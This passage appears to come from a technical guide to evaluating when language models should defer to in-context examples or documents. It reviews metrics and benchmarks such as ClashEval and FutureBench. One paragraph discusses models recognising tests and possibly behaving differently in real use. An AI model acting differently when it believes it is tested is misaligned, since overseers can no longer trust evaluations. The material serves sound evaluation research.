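B: π(0.6 − 0.4) + (1 − π)(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8 − 0.6π

The lines cross where 2.2π = 1.6, so A scores higher only if more than about 73% of conflicting sets are intended.

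Depending on the test, a single average can favor either of these two models or make them look equally good. A flipped-label test that marks every reversed answer as correct gives A 90% and B 60%. A poisoning test that marks every reversed answer as wrong gives A 10% and B 90%. A test with eight sets of intended reversals for every three sets of mistaken ones gives both models 68%.

Signal detection theory gives two numbers that don't depend on the mixture. Let H be the following rate on intended sets and M the rate on mistaken ones. Then

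sensitivity = z(H) − z(M)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(M)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve (z is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%). A has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of −1.28, so it follows readily and doesn't distinguish the sets at all. B has a sensitivity of 1.53 and a criterion of 0.51, so it distinguishes them fairly well but is reluctant to follow.

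B's reluctance may be fixable. If a developer could make B readier to follow without changing its sensitivity, it could follow 90% of intended sets and 40% of mistaken ones. Its score would then be 0.2 + 0.6π, which beats A at every π below 1. These are the scores per 100 sets, with two fixed rules for comparison:

| Share of sets intended (π) | A | B | B, readier to follow | Always follow | Never follow |
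|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −64 | 74 | 26 | −80 | 80 |
| 25% | −40 | 65 | 35 | −50 | 50 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 40 | 35 | 65 | 50 | −50 |
| 90% | 64 | 26 | 74 | 80 | −80 |

Every such graph should include the fixed rules. A beats B when π is 75%, but always following the examples beats A whenever π is above one half. B's judgement is useful only when π is between about 14% and 69%, where B beats both fixed rules.

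Telling the model what π is can move the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with models that judged whether a text was written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Sensitivity changed much less. A team can't assume its model will respond this way, so a policy that takes π as a setting needs a separate run at each value.

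The graph should also show the uncertainty. With 100 intended sets, B's true following rate could be from about 50% to 70%, and that alone could put the crossing point anywhere from 67% to 80%. Each set counts once, no matter how many reviews it labels.

### Benchmarks that test both directions

*ClashEval* (2024) is a useful model for testing a deference policy, although it uses documents instead of demonstrations. Wu, Wu and Zou collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered the answer by different amounts. A dose might become 0.1 to 10 times the true figure, a year might move by up to a century, and a name might become a similar name, an invented one or a comical one. Each model answered the questions without the document, with the original document and with the altered versions.

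The design produces conflicts in both directions, because sometimes the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a test with only false documents would give top marks to a model that ignored them all. They call following a false document over a correct memory context bias, and keeping a wrong memory over a correct document prior bias. These are the rates at which each model did so:

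| Model | Followed a false document when its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the document was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

The paper's summary lists biases half this size, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o's context bias. These figures seem to be divided by the number of conflicts of both kinds, although the paper's definition refers to only one kind. Anyone comparing a new model with these results should check which denominator they are using.

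The accuracy column weights the two directions equally, so it describes a deployment in which π is 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini are nearly tied in that column, but GPT-4o was right more often when the document was right (90.3% against 86.0%), and Gemini was right more often when its memory was right (38.8% against 32.7%). The two models are equally accurate when π is about 59%, and GPT-4o is the better choice above that.

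ClashEval's documents give the models some basis for judgement. Models followed an altered document less often when the alteration was larger and when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this confidence to correct the models. They ranked the probability of each answer from memory against other answers from memory, did the same for answers given with a document, and kept the answer from memory when it ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but its prior bias quadrupled, a drawback that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

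The models in that table are now old. Pham and Tran's ClashEval results from October 2026 show that a lopsided mix of altered and unaltered passages can skew a ranking. With Llama, GenRead came out ahead when most passages were altered, but it scored 53.9 points below Pham and Tran's own system on the unaltered ones.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, extend the idea to 3,629 questions about dated news events. Each question has a passage supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and one that doesn't answer it. They ran the questions with several prompts. Their baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, while a "Verify" prompt told it to check that the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it or abstain:

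| Model and events | False answers adopted, baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Right with a true passage, baseline | Right with a true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before its training cutoff | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini, before its training cutoff | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1, after its training cutoff | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini, after its training cutoff | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

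On older events, asking the models to verify the passage made them worse in both directions. Lai and Huang attribute much of this to the prompt giving priority to the passage. They report that a different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and put the model's knowledge first, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the Verify prompt had displaced. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than a percentage point.

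For questions about recent events, the models had no usable cue for telling true passages from false ones. They could answer at most 10% of those questions from memory, and the true and false passages had the same style and length. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers and got 86.9% right with true passages, about what one would expect from a reader with no way to tell them apart, so these results reveal little about its judgement. The same questions will start to test judgement as later models learn about these events. Lai and Huang recommend rerunning the old questions, adding new ones, and reporting the two sets of results separately.

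### How the test can mislead

Models may have seen the test data in training. *DCR* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 67.6% on a standard set of film reviews, on which the model scored 94.6%. If a model has memorised a review's label, flipping the label contradicts that memory as well as the label's ordinary meaning, so the test may understate how readily the model would adopt a convention for new reviews. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a check that compares the model's confidence with and without other examples from the same dataset. Extra examples usually raise confidence on unseen data and lower it on memorised data. Testing on newly written reviews avoids the problem.

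When a task has only two labels, a model that guesses or repeats one label can appear to follow the examples. The labels should therefore be balanced in both the examples and the test items, and at least one task should have three or more labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) lists a bias towards label words that were common in training, which the evaluation should also control for.

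A model that grades answers can face the same conflict between context and prior knowledge as the model under test. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models whether a candidate answer matched the reference. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges were especially likely to reject answers that matched the replaced reference, as a model's answers do when it correctly follows a user's new convention. A short program can grade one-word labels instead. For longer answers, the team should first test the judge on answer keys that contradict ordinary knowledge.

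It also matters which model wrote the false passages. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote them. They limited its own accuracy to 63.0%, while three Claude models given the same passages scored 76% to 79%. Gemini may be worse at resisting false passages in general, or it may be more easily misled by its own writing. Using passages from at least two models would help separate these explanations.

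Models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A model that recognises a flipped-label test might follow the labels because such tests usually reward that, then behave differently with a customer's data. It is unclear how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in 37 open models that detecting a test and acting on it can diverge substantially. The practical safeguard is to build the test from real prompts and compare its results with a hand-checked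 sample of conflicts from actual use.

A single prompt template can also determine the result, as the Verify prompt did. ClashEval found a similar but smaller effect. GPT-4 followed documents less under a "loose" prompt that invited judgement than under a "strict" one. An evaluation should therefore test several wordings, including the one used in the product, and report the worst result alongside the average.

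### A minimum standard

A policy can pass all these checks and still have learned only to follow the cue. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on questions with a note marking one option, and the training answers were always correct. When the note had always been right in training, the models followed it almost every time, even when it marked a wrong option. On commonsense questions, their accuracy without the note stayed high, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. If an outsider could mark examples as "verified", a team that trains a model to trust that mark should test the model on bad examples that carry it.

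The test should also include a kind of conflict that wasn't used to build the policy. For example, if the developers tuned the policy on reversed film labels with an explicit instruction, they could test it on support tickets where the only cue is who edited the examples. A held-out test of this kind showed that Pham and Tran's selector was overconfident.

Before claiming that a policy works, a team should be able to show that:

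1. The test contains matched prompts in which following is right and in which it is wrong, with a cue that people can use to tell them apart.
2. The model's following rate is clearly higher on the intended sets than on the mistaken ones, with at least 100 separate sets of each kind.
3. The policy beats always following, never following and the unmodified model across the range of π that the team expects, and the team says how it estimated that range.
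4. The improvement doesn't come only from abstaining or asking more, and accuracy with ordinary, correct examples hasn't fallen by more than a limit set in advance.
5. The result holds for several prompt wordings and example orders.
6. The result holds for at least one held-out kind of conflict, with the policy and its thresholds frozen beforehand.
7. The model still refuses what it refused before, however many examples the prompt contains.

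Passing a test with 100 example sets of each kind supports a claim about ordinary errors but not about rare disasters. Even if none of 100 mistaken sets misleads the model, the true rate at which such sets mislead it could still be about 3%. If one bad set could lead the model to mislabel ten thousand records, the team needs a larger test or a person who checks the examples first.
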